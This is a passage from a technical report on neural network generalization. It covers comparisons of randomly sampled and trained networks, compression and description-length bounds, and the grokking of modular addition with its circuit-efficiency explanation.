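When the training set is very small, researchers can draw real networks at random instead of relying on a Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) with a procedure they call guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random repeatedly until the network classifies every training example correctly. They also tried a method that searches by making trial changes to the weights, without computing gradients. In their experiments with few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent.

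It may seem odd that guessing should produce a network that generalizes. Suppose a guess fits 100 two-class examples after a million tries. A function that is wrong on 20 percent of inputs has a 0.8^100 chance of passing, or about 2 in 10 billion, so the chance that any function this bad passed within the million tries is at most about 1 in 5,000. An early success is thus good evidence of accuracy, and early successes happen only if the architecture makes suitable functions common. With 100 random labels, the search would typically need something like 10^30 tries, and success would mean nothing. (The same reasoning yields formal guarantees, which the next section takes up.)

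Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also compared random and trained networks that fit small training sets perfectly, but reached a less favorable result. The random networks generalized worse than the trained ones in their experiments, which used at most 32 training examples. Making the networks wider improved generalization only when gradient descent had trained them, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Making them deeper hurt generalization in both random and trained networks, which they attribute to the architecture. They argue that Chiang and colleagues found otherwise because of how they initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

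Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that results in favor of random sampling tended to come from larger training sets, and tested sizes in between. They used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. A random walk flips a few weights at a time, with a growing penalty for returning to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the penalties give the number of weight settings that produce each one. The results below are for their basic network of 75,958 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training set perfectly.

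| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

A typical random network that fits 600 digits scores 75 percent, far above chance, so the architecture alone strongly favors solutions that generalize. Gradient descent adds to this preference in every row. Pakman and colleagues stress that its lead generally shrinks as the training set grows, and suggest that this reconciles the earlier results. They are right if the lead is measured in percentage points. But on MNIST, the random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure the lead grows. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Three training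 set sizes, none above 600, are too few to show how the lead would change with more data.

### Bad solutions close to good ones

Gradient descent might also avoid bad solutions simply because there are none near its path. Huang and colleagues showed that there are plenty. They "poisoned" the loss by adding a term that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples:

(1 − β) × (loss on the training set) + β × (loss for giving correct answers on the poison set).

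A large enough network can drive both terms to zero, so that it classifies the training set perfectly and gets most other examples wrong. On a two-class toy dataset, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent test accuracy. Training with the poisoned loss from points along that run's path led to nearby networks that fit the training set almost perfectly but scored under 53 percent on the test set, close to chance. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 97.1 percent test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2 percent, although both fit every training image.

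Huang and colleagues explain the difference by volume. They moved away from each solution in 3,000 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss rose above 0.1. On SVHN, they estimate that the region around a good solution is larger than the region around a bad one by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. A modest difference in width is enough to produce that gap, because with 269,722 parameters, a region that is 10 percent wider in every direction has about 10^11,000 times the volume.

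The exact figure is not very reliable. The estimate raises each measured distance to the power of the number of parameters, so the few longest distances determine nearly all of it. Comparing single regions also ignores how many regions of each kind there are, and a larger number of bad solutions might partly offset their smaller size. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) confirms that poisoned solutions occupy smaller volumes, but it also describes small solutions that generalize well, so volume does not reliably indicate how well a single network generalizes.

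An experiment by Huang and colleagues separates large volume from short description. They trained networks to separate red points from blue ones, with a circle as the ideal boundary. When the gap between the inner rings of points was wide, training found the circle. When the gap was narrow, a circle still separated the colors, but it passed so close to many points that small changes to the weights would have misclassified some of them. The networks then learned irregular boundaries that picked out red points one group at a time and stayed well away from the more numerous blue ones. These boundaries take longer to describe than a circle, which needs only a center and a radius, but they are less sensitive to the exact weights.

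### Architectures with other preferences

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In the supplement to the 2025 study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that in the extreme case of infinitely deep tanh networks with large random weights, every function is equally likely. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and others argue that each architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, and that this bias is already visible when the weights are random. The level is low in common networks because they use ReLU units (which output max(*z*, 0)), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and normalization layers.

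In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a bias toward simple solutions is always best. They used an outer round of training to choose the activation function for each task. For image classification, this produced a function almost identical to ReLU. For several other tasks, it produced functions that push the network toward more complex solutions, and these performed better than ReLU. The usual bias therefore seems to suit images but not every task. It is also partly a result of engineers choosing ReLU because it worked on the problems they cared about.

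The direct evidence comes from small systems. Valle Pérez and colleagues could count functions only because there were just 128 inputs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often failed to fit their network's targets, so they used a variant that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. Pakman and colleagues needed up to three weeks of computing for 600 images and a network with weights of ±1. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that guess-and-check matched gradient descent on very simple tasks, which is weak evidence about language models. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds.

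Lempel–Ziv complexity is only a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the order of the inputs, and it rates the digits of π as complex although a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw signs of this weakness when their networks generalized on some targets that had the highest Lempel–Ziv score but were not random.

For images, the researchers used the critical sample ratio instead, and the two measures can disagree sharply. Evenness has the highest possible critical sample ratio, 100 percent, but close to the lowest Lempel–Ziv complexity. On 7-bit inputs, Mingard and colleagues report that the alternating string 0101… turned up much more often than the average function with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which is evidence of a preference for short descriptions in particular. They say they know of no comparison of the measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The image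 experiments therefore support a preference for smooth functions, but they don't establish whether those functions are also short to describe.

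## Compressing networks trained on real and random labels

The most direct way to test whether a trained network has a short description is to compress it as far as possible. If a network trained on real labels has learned something like a rule, it should fit in fewer bits than a table of those labels, while a network that has memorized random labels should need at least as many bits as a table of them.

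### The two-part code

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this setup to measure how well networks compress their training labels.

Alice could simply send the table, which takes 166,096 bits. Or she could use a two-part code, in which she sends a model and then whatever Bob needs to get from the model's predictions to the true labels:

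total = *L*(model) + *L*(labels given the model).

If the model gives each class a probability, a label with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A label with a probability of 90 percent takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 percent takes 6.6 bits. The sum of these bits over the training set is the usual training loss of a classifier. Ordinary training therefore minimizes the label bits without penalizing the model bits.

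A model that only names a class might be wrong on 5 percent of the training images, or 2,500 of them. Alice needs about 14,300 bits to tell Bob which images these are, and 2,500 × log₂ 9 ≈ 7,900 bits to tell him which of the nine other classes is right for each. The corrections come to about 22,200 bits, so Alice saves bits only if she can send the model in less than about 143,900 bits, or 18 kilobytes. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception from the random-label test takes 52.8 million bits, more than 300 times as much as the table, so she would need a much shorter code for the parameters.

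For random labels, the counting argument from the first section settles the matter without an experiment. Blier and Ollivier use it to prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), every code needs at least

*n* log₂ *K* − δ − 1

bits for *n* random labels from *K* classes, even if it makes use of the images. With δ = 10, that is 166,085 bits for CIFAR-10. Nobody can write down a network that fits all the random labels in fewer bits than this, apart from the fixed cost of a program that runs the network. True labels have no such minimum. One code that brings a network trained on them well below 166,000 bits is enough to show a difference, whereas a code that fails to do so proves little, since a better one may exist.

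### Sending the labels without the network

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the CIFAR-10 labels. The entries marked "over" count only the model bits.

| Code | Thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Table of labels | 166 | 10% |
| Every parameter at 32 bits | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Best network compression listed | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Training only 2,900 numbers | over 92.8 | 70% |
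| Variational code | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Methods that shrink networks for use on phones still leave them far larger than the table. Training only 2,900 numbers gives a much smaller model, but if it is also wrong on 30 percent of the training images, corrections of the kind above would add about 92,000 bits and cancel the saving. The variational code encodes each weight only as precisely as necessary. It can compress networks to less than the size of the table, but the ones it compresses best are small and not very accurate.

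Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, a training program and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels as a plain table, and both of them train the network on these labels, which gives them identical copies. She uses its predictions to encode the next block of labels. Both then retrain on everything she has sent so far, and they continue in this way to the end. The total is

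*L*_preq = Σ −log₂ *p*(*y_i* | *x_i*),

where each probability comes from a network trained only on earlier blocks. With a VGG convolutional network, the 50,000 labels took 45,300 bits, or 0.9 bits each. The cost per label fell below that of the table after about 1,000 images, though it took 5,000 to make up for poor predictions at the start.

At the end, Bob has both the labels and the trained network. Given the images and the training program, a network trained on real labels therefore has a description about a quarter as long as the shortest possible one for random labels. Real labels clearly take fewer bits, but Bob could not rebuild the network without the training images, which take about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed and are not counted in the code length. A kernel machine, which stores every training image and predicts by similarity, could also do well by this measure. A short prequential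 code is therefore evidence that the labels follow a learnable pattern, but not that the network has become a compact algorithm.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to separate the bits that describe the network from the bits that describe the labels. They subtract the final network's training loss, in bits, from the prequential length and call the remainder the regret. They prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights, under a code that assigns short codewords to weights that the training procedure often produces on those images. The proof requires a condition that fails when the weights nearly identify the training labels, so it does not cover networks that have memorized random labels.

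Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with only 0.25 for an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set. But the regret compares the loss on each block before and after training on it, and the gap compares the loss on test images with the loss on training images, so the two would tend to move together whether or not short descriptions help networks generalize. Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee on test error, but it multiplies the regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95 percent confidence. A regret of 45,000 bits would then count as 1.8 million, and the guarantee would not rule out any error rate.

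### Writing down the weights

A description that stands on its own has to include the weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, explain why these might compress well. If noise in one layer has little effect on the output, one can replace that layer with a cruder version. For a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *M*, they measure how much random noise grows relative to the signal:

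sensitivity = ‖*M*‖_F² ‖*x*‖² / ‖*Mx*‖²,

where ‖*M*‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of *M*. A layer of 100 × 100 weights that stretches every direction equally has a sensitivity of 100. If it passes on only one direction, and the signal lies along it, the sensitivity is 1. Two lists of 100 numbers are then enough to write the layer down, instead of 10,000 separate weights.

Arora and colleagues injected noise at one layer of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it faded rapidly in the layers above. They also cite an experiment in which a related kind of stability improved as networks learned to generalize and was absent in networks trained on random data. So robustness to noise and short description seem to be associated in networks, although they are different measures of simplicity.

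Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks during training instead of afterwards:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ and a large matrix *P* at random from a seed, which takes almost no bits to send.
2. Train only a short list of numbers *w*, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + *Pw*.
3. Round each number in *w* to one of a few levels, and adjust the levels during training too.
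4. Give the most common levels the shortest codes.

If *w* has *d* numbers and *k* levels, and the levels have an entropy of *H* bits per number, the total is at most about

*dH* + *k*(16 + log₂ *d*) + 2 bits.

With 5,000 numbers, eight levels and an entropy of 2 bits per number, the compressed network takes about 10,200 bits. This is far below 143,900 bits, the size at which a model with 5 percent training error stops saving bits. The formula does not include the number of weights in the full network.

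*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects description length with the share of parameter space, the measure used in the experiments on random networks. Alice needs to send the weights only precisely enough to keep the loss within some tolerance ε of its minimum. If the volume of the region that meets this tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, Alice needs about λ log₂(1/ε) bits to specify it. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. For a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is *w*₁², the other weight can take any value and Alice doesn't need to send it, so λ = ½.

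The paper also shows that, for large datasets, there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with encoding the data using the true probabilities, grows as λ log *n*. This gives a rough idea of what compression requires. On CIFAR-10, each unit of λ adds log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. If every weight in the small Inception mattered independently, λ would be half the number of weights, and the model would take about 12.9 million bits to encode. To get below 143,900 bits, λ would have to be about 1 percent as large.

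### What a short description guarantees

The first section of this report used a bound that ties description length to generalization. It follows from a short argument. If someone picks a function before looking at the data, the chance that its true risk exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). To cover all functions at once, allow a function with an *L*-bit description a chance of failure of δ · 2^(−*L*). In a code where no description is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ · 2^(−*L*) and solving for ε gives

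gap ≤ √( (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ).

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.26 if *L* is 10,000 bits and at most about 1 if *L* is 143,900 bits. A network can therefore compress its training labels slightly and still get a bound that guarantees nothing.

Lotfi and colleagues use a tighter relative of this formula to guarantee a test error below 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10. The best comparable figure they list from earlier work is 90 percent, the error rate of random guessing. The 58.2 percent guarantee implies that the compressed network and its corrections together take less than about 141,000 bits, whatever the network's training error. This code is therefore also shorter than the table, without assuming that Bob already has the training images. On ImageNet the guarantee is 93.5 percent, which is weak but better than the 99.9 percent error of random guessing. *Non-Vacuous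 Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extends the approach to language models.

Lotfi and colleagues also report a much better bound for CIFAR-10, 16.6 percent, which Wilson cites to show how tight such bounds can be. They first train a network on part of the data, then measure description length relative to that network. The result is weak evidence about compression, because the starting network already contains most of what can be learned from the labels. Lotfi and colleagues show that testing the starting network on the rest of the training data gives about as good a guarantee, so they consider the 58.2 percent bound more informative.

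Even that figure applies to the compressed network, which may not fit the training data as well as an ordinary one. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own theorem. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that a bound that tolerates a large training error may reflect how good the compression method is more than why the original network generalizes. It also finds that Lotfi and colleagues' complexity term barely changes as the training set grows.

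### Does shortness explain generalization?

Wilson argues that bounds like these already account for the puzzles raised by random labels and double descent. Zhang and colleagues had asked for a measure of simplicity that distinguishes real labels from random ones, and description length is such a measure. It also gives a reason for the second descent, since larger networks past the peak reach a similar training error but can be compressed further. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference, like the one in the polynomial example, that favors simple solutions without ruling any out.

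Sterkenburg and colleagues object, as described in the first section, that a preference for individually simple models helps only if the world happens to be one where such models do well. The bound above partly answers them, because it gives a guarantee for an individual network and requires only independent examples from one source and a code that nobody adjusts after seeing the data. But the network need not be simple in any ordinary sense. Before looking at the data, Alice could give a one-bit name to any irregular table, and the bound for that table would be valid and very tight. The table would have almost no chance of fitting all 50,000 labels, but if it did, it would almost certainly be right on new images too. The guarantee works because only a few functions can have short names, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. It therefore depends on the size of a class of functions,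 which is also how the classical theory defines simplicity, according to Sterkenburg and colleagues. They point out that Wilson's theorem is essentially an old method for balancing fit against the size of the class.

Lotfi and colleagues point to structure in real data to explain why networks that fit real images have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world is simple, whether people collect and label data in ways that produce simple patterns, or whether each kind of data needs its own explanation, but they do not endorse any of these answers.

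The choice of code also matters in practice. Lotfi and colleagues found that shuffling the pixels of the images worsened their guarantee. If the same rearrangement applies to every image, a program could undo it with about 8,800 extra bits, but a code built around convolutional networks cannot express it concisely. The compressed size under such a code therefore depends partly on how well the data suit the architecture. For ordinary codes and large datasets, the choice has a limited effect. An extra 10,000 bits for translating from one code to another would raise the bound on the gap from 0.26 to 0.37.

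Noisy labels are a more serious problem for Wilson's claim. Suppose 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random. A network that fits them all has to store which labels are wrong and which class each wrong label gives, and this takes about 67,800 bits in any code. The bound on the network's gap therefore cannot be lower than 0.69, even if fitting the noise does no harm and the actual gap is only 0.2. Description length separates real labels from random ones, but the bound is loose when a network fits noisy labels perfectly without harm, which is the case that seemed puzzling.

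Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, avoid the dispute by openly assuming that a short program in a simple language produces the labels. They consider the network with the shortest description that fits all the labels. For the task of telling whether a number between 1 and *N* is prime, such a network fitted to *n* random examples has an error rate at most of the order of (ln *N*)/*n*. A network that always answered "not prime" would have an error rate of about 1/ln *N*, so the result is informative once *n* is much larger than (ln *N*)². With a fraction ρ of the labels corrupted, the error rate is of the order of ρ + 1/*n*. This fully explains generalization for an ideal learner, but it applies to real networks only if training finds a description nearly as short as the shortest one.

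### Does training look for short descriptions?

Blier and Ollivier used the variational code to train a perceptron on MNIST to minimize the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the labels. With random labels, the perceptron did not memorize them. It stored nothing in its weights and gave every class the same probability, so the total was the same as for a table of the labels. With true labels, the total was well below that of the table, and about half of it described the weights. Ordinary gradient descent makes the same perceptron memorize the random labels, so it evidently does not trade fit for shorter weights at anything close to one bit for one bit. It could still be biased toward shorter descriptions among networks that fit equally well.

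A penalty on large weights might create such a preference. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies networks that apply the same layers over and over and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. As the function *f* becomes more complex, the smallest squared norm of any such network that computes *f* approaches

δ² · *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

where *K*(*f*) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The reason is that every nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, and most of the information lies in where the nonzero weights are. Pointing to one of them takes a number of bits that grows as the logarithm of how many there are.

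This fits the toy model of Chatterjee and Zielinski, in which the minimum-norm solution was not the shortest one. Weights in that model could be arbitrarily small, so keeping a little weight on each private pattern added little to the norm. If the weights had to be whole numbers, the pure rule would have had the smallest norm. However, Musat's theorem describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may not find, and ordinary image classifiers do not loop.

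Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether ordinary training chooses between patterns as a two-part code would. A rule that takes *L* bits to describe and leaves *c* bits of uncertainty per label costs *L* + *Nc* for *N* examples. A longer rule 2 that predicts better than rule 1 therefore becomes the cheaper choice once *N* exceeds

*N*\* = (*L*₂ − *L*₁) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

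Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two groups in which the colors had opposite meanings. In one setting, three quarters of the images came from the same group, so color alone gave the right answer 75 percent of the time and left 0.81 bits per label to encode. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. If the shape rule took 700 more bits to describe than the color rule and left 0.11 bits per label, the switch from color to shape would come at 1,000 images.

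In another setting, the groups were the same size, so color was useless by itself, and 15 percent of the labels were flipped. Each image also carried a watermark, one of 50 random patterns belonging to its group. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the group and then use the color to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones.

Marty and colleagues estimated *L* for each feature by prequential coding, on data where only that feature was informative. They then trained small perceptrons on datasets of many sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. With noisier colors, the networks switched to shape at smaller dataset sizes, and with more watermark patterns, they switched to watermarks at larger ones. The networks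 switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

The agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how description length is measured. In prequential coding, a feature has a short description if the network can learn it from few examples, so the experiment partly shows that networks start to use a feature when they have enough examples to learn it. The result is still informative because measurements of each feature alone predicted which one the networks would use when several were present. The watermark setting also shows that minimizing description length does not always favor the more general rule. With enough data, the networks switched from a rule about the shapes of digits to one that relied on a memorized list of 100 patterns, because the list saved more label bits than it took to store.

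## Modular addition: a stored table replaced by an algorithm

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic can switch from a memorized list to a rule, the reverse of what Marty and colleagues' networks did as their data grew. Researchers have found both solutions inside a single network.

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It trains on some of the pairs with their answers, and the rest are the test set.

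### Learning the rule late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no improvement until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. They named this late generalization grokking. Generalization took longer with smaller training sets. On one table, when the training set was 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing another 1 percent of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent.

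They also tried a partial version of the random-label test, replacing the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still fit its whole training set, so the networks evidently had enough capacity to store the table. Up to 1,000 wrong answers had little effect on generalization.

However, the networks did not generalize on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. This rule is only a few symbols longer than addition, so training can fail to find a rule even when it is short.

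Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 percent of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. Training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, while test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

### Addition on a circle

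The trained network adds by combining angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *w_k* · *a*, where *w_k* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It does this for several values of *k*, called key frequencies. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles. If *A* is the angle for *a* and *B* the angle for *b*, the sine and cosine of their sum are

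   cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* · cos *B* − sin *A* · sin *B*,

   sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* · cos *B* + cos *A* · sin *B*.

3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w_k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 if *c* is right.
4. It adds up these values over the key frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Angles wrap around after a full turn, just as sums wrap around in modular addition. With *k* = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

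One frequency would be enough to get every answer right, but only narrowly, with the right answer scoring 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. With the five frequencies above, all weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the waves peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this description by editing the network's output. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance or below. Removing everything else cut the test loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting performance. Other training runs produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add pictures of numbers, so the algorithm is not limited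 to transformers that read symbols.

The same edits, repeated throughout training, show when the algorithm formed. Keeping only the key frequencies measures how well the algorithm works alone, and removing them measures how well the network does on its training pairs from memory. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, though its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared. The jump in accuracy came after the algorithm had formed, once the memorized answers had stopped interfering with it. The sum of squared weights fell slowly in the second period and sharply in the third, which led Nanda and colleagues to attribute both the algorithm's formation and the disappearance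 of the memorized answers to weight decay.

### What the table costs

Storing an answer between 0 and 112 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits. A table of the 3,830 training answers therefore takes about 26,000 bits, and each additional pair adds 6.8 bits. The network has about 227,000 parameters, judging by its published dimensions, so storing the table would take roughly 0.1 bit per parameter, about the same as for the small Inception on random labels.

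The algorithm's description is the same length however many pairs there are. Choosing five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes 22 bits, and the remaining instructions are fixed. The network's version is much longer because it has to store the position of each of the 113 numbers on each circle. This small lookup table inside the algorithm grows with the modulus, not with the number of training pairs.

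If the cost of the table matters, networks should turn to the rule sooner when there is more to store. Nanda and colleagues tried other moduli, each time training on 30 percent of the pairs:

| Modulus | Training pairs | Size of the table | Result with the original weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 | 4,800 bits | memorized and never generalized |
| 113 | 3,830 | 26,000 bits | memorized, then generalized |
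| 401 | 48,240 | 417,000 bits | generalized at once |

With modulus 113, training on 60 percent or more of the pairs also removed the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) similarly finds that the range of model sizes with consistent grokking narrows as the modulus grows. But the size of the table cannot be the only factor. For networks trained on 10 percent of the pairs with modulus 401, the table takes about 139,000 bits, five times as many as in the main experiment, and those networks memorized the pairs but never generalized.

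### Confidence per unit of weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an account of why the network gives up a table that already fits. A network scores each possible answer, and these scores, called logits, become probabilities. Once every training answer is right, the training loss can still fall if the logits grow, because the network becomes more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes:

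total loss = training loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²,

where θ is the list of all the weights and α is the strength of the decay. If two mechanisms inside the network (two "circuits") both give the right answers, the total is lower when most of the weight goes to the more efficient one, meaning the one that produces the same logits with a smaller norm. For grokking to occur, the circuit that generalizes must be more efficient and must also take longer to learn. Otherwise the network would use it from the start.

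Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with just these ingredients. Both circuits were lookup tables, one of which happened to have the right test answers. The account therefore requires the winning circuit to have a low weight norm, but not to be short or an algorithm.

A network trained on random sums can only memorize, so its entire norm must go to storing the table. Among many such networks, trained with different amounts of data and weight decay, those that memorized more pairs needed a larger norm to reach a given logit. For networks that had learned the trigonometric algorithm, the norm did not depend on the number of pairs. This use of random labels is more informative than showing that networks can fit them, because it measures the norm needed to store the table, which can be compared with the norm needed for the rule. The norms varied a good deal from run to run,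 and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some of the generalizing ones.

If the table requires larger weights with each added pair and the rule does not, the two should require equally large weights at some critical dataset size. Below that size, training should favor the table even in a network that has already learned the rule. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. With few enough pairs, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, an effect they call ungrokking. Test accuracy dropped sharply at a dataset size that was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the account predicts.

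Ungrokking is the best evidence that training on modular addition favors some solutions over others, rather than just finding some earlier. The network started with a rule that fit every remaining training example, yet further training replaced that rule with a stored table.

Other results fit this account less well. In a sweep of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at partial test accuracy. Varma and colleagues had suggested this might happen near the critical size. One of these networks reached about 70 percent with roughly 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that started from the rule ended at that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The critical size therefore depends on where training starts, and Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified. With modulus 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalized when the weight decay was five times as strong,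 although on this account its strength should affect only how long the switch takes. The runs with weaker decay may have ended before the switch.

### Smaller weights or a shorter program?

A model with only two weights shows how pressure on weight norm can produce addition. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains the model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from weights of (−1, 1). Within about ten steps the weights are near (0, 2). These weights fit the example, but the model doubles the second number and ignores the first. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 toward its point of smallest norm, (1, 1), and after a few hundred steps the model adds correctly.

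The model reaches the right answer here partly by luck. If the true rule had been "double the second number", the model would have had the correct rule after ten steps, and weight decay would then have removed it.

The evidence from the larger networks also suggests a preference for low norm over short description length. In an ordinary programming language, modular addition can be written as (a+b)%113, which takes 72 bits at eight bits per character. A table of just 11 answers is longer than that. A learner that minimized description length in such a language would therefore keep the rule for almost any dataset, yet networks that had learned to add were already losing the rule with 900 pairs, whose table takes about 6,100 bits. The rule may be much longer in a code suited to neural networks, but then the preference is for what is easy to build in a transformer.

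The network's use of five frequencies supports the same reading. A network with one frequency would have a shorter description and still give the right answers. The extra frequencies widen the gap between the right answer's score and the others, so the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights instead of their squares and so tends to push many weights to exactly zero. Networks with few nonzero weights should be shorter to write down, but none of these runs grokked. Runs with dropout, which favors redundancy, sometimes did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the trigonometric algorithm must be spread over many neurons. They tried only three strengths of the ℓ₁ penalty, so a weaker one might have allowed grokking.

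### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of the efficiency account, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run described above. On another task, weight decay reduced the amount of data their networks needed by more than half. But decay toward the starting weights instead of toward zero worked almost as well, so a preference for small weights cannot explain the whole benefit.

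Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to starting with weights so large that the network can fit the training data but generalizes poorly. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large starting weights matter because they make training "lazy". A lazy network fits its data with very small relative changes to its weights, so its output stays close to

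*f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where *w*₀ is the list of starting weights. This is a linear model on fixed features, equivalent to a kernel machine. If the random starting features suit the task badly, such a model can fit the training set and still fail on new inputs. Generalization comes later, when the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant, because a larger constant makes training lazier without changing the starting weights. Raising it lengthened the delay, and lowering it could remove the delay altogether.

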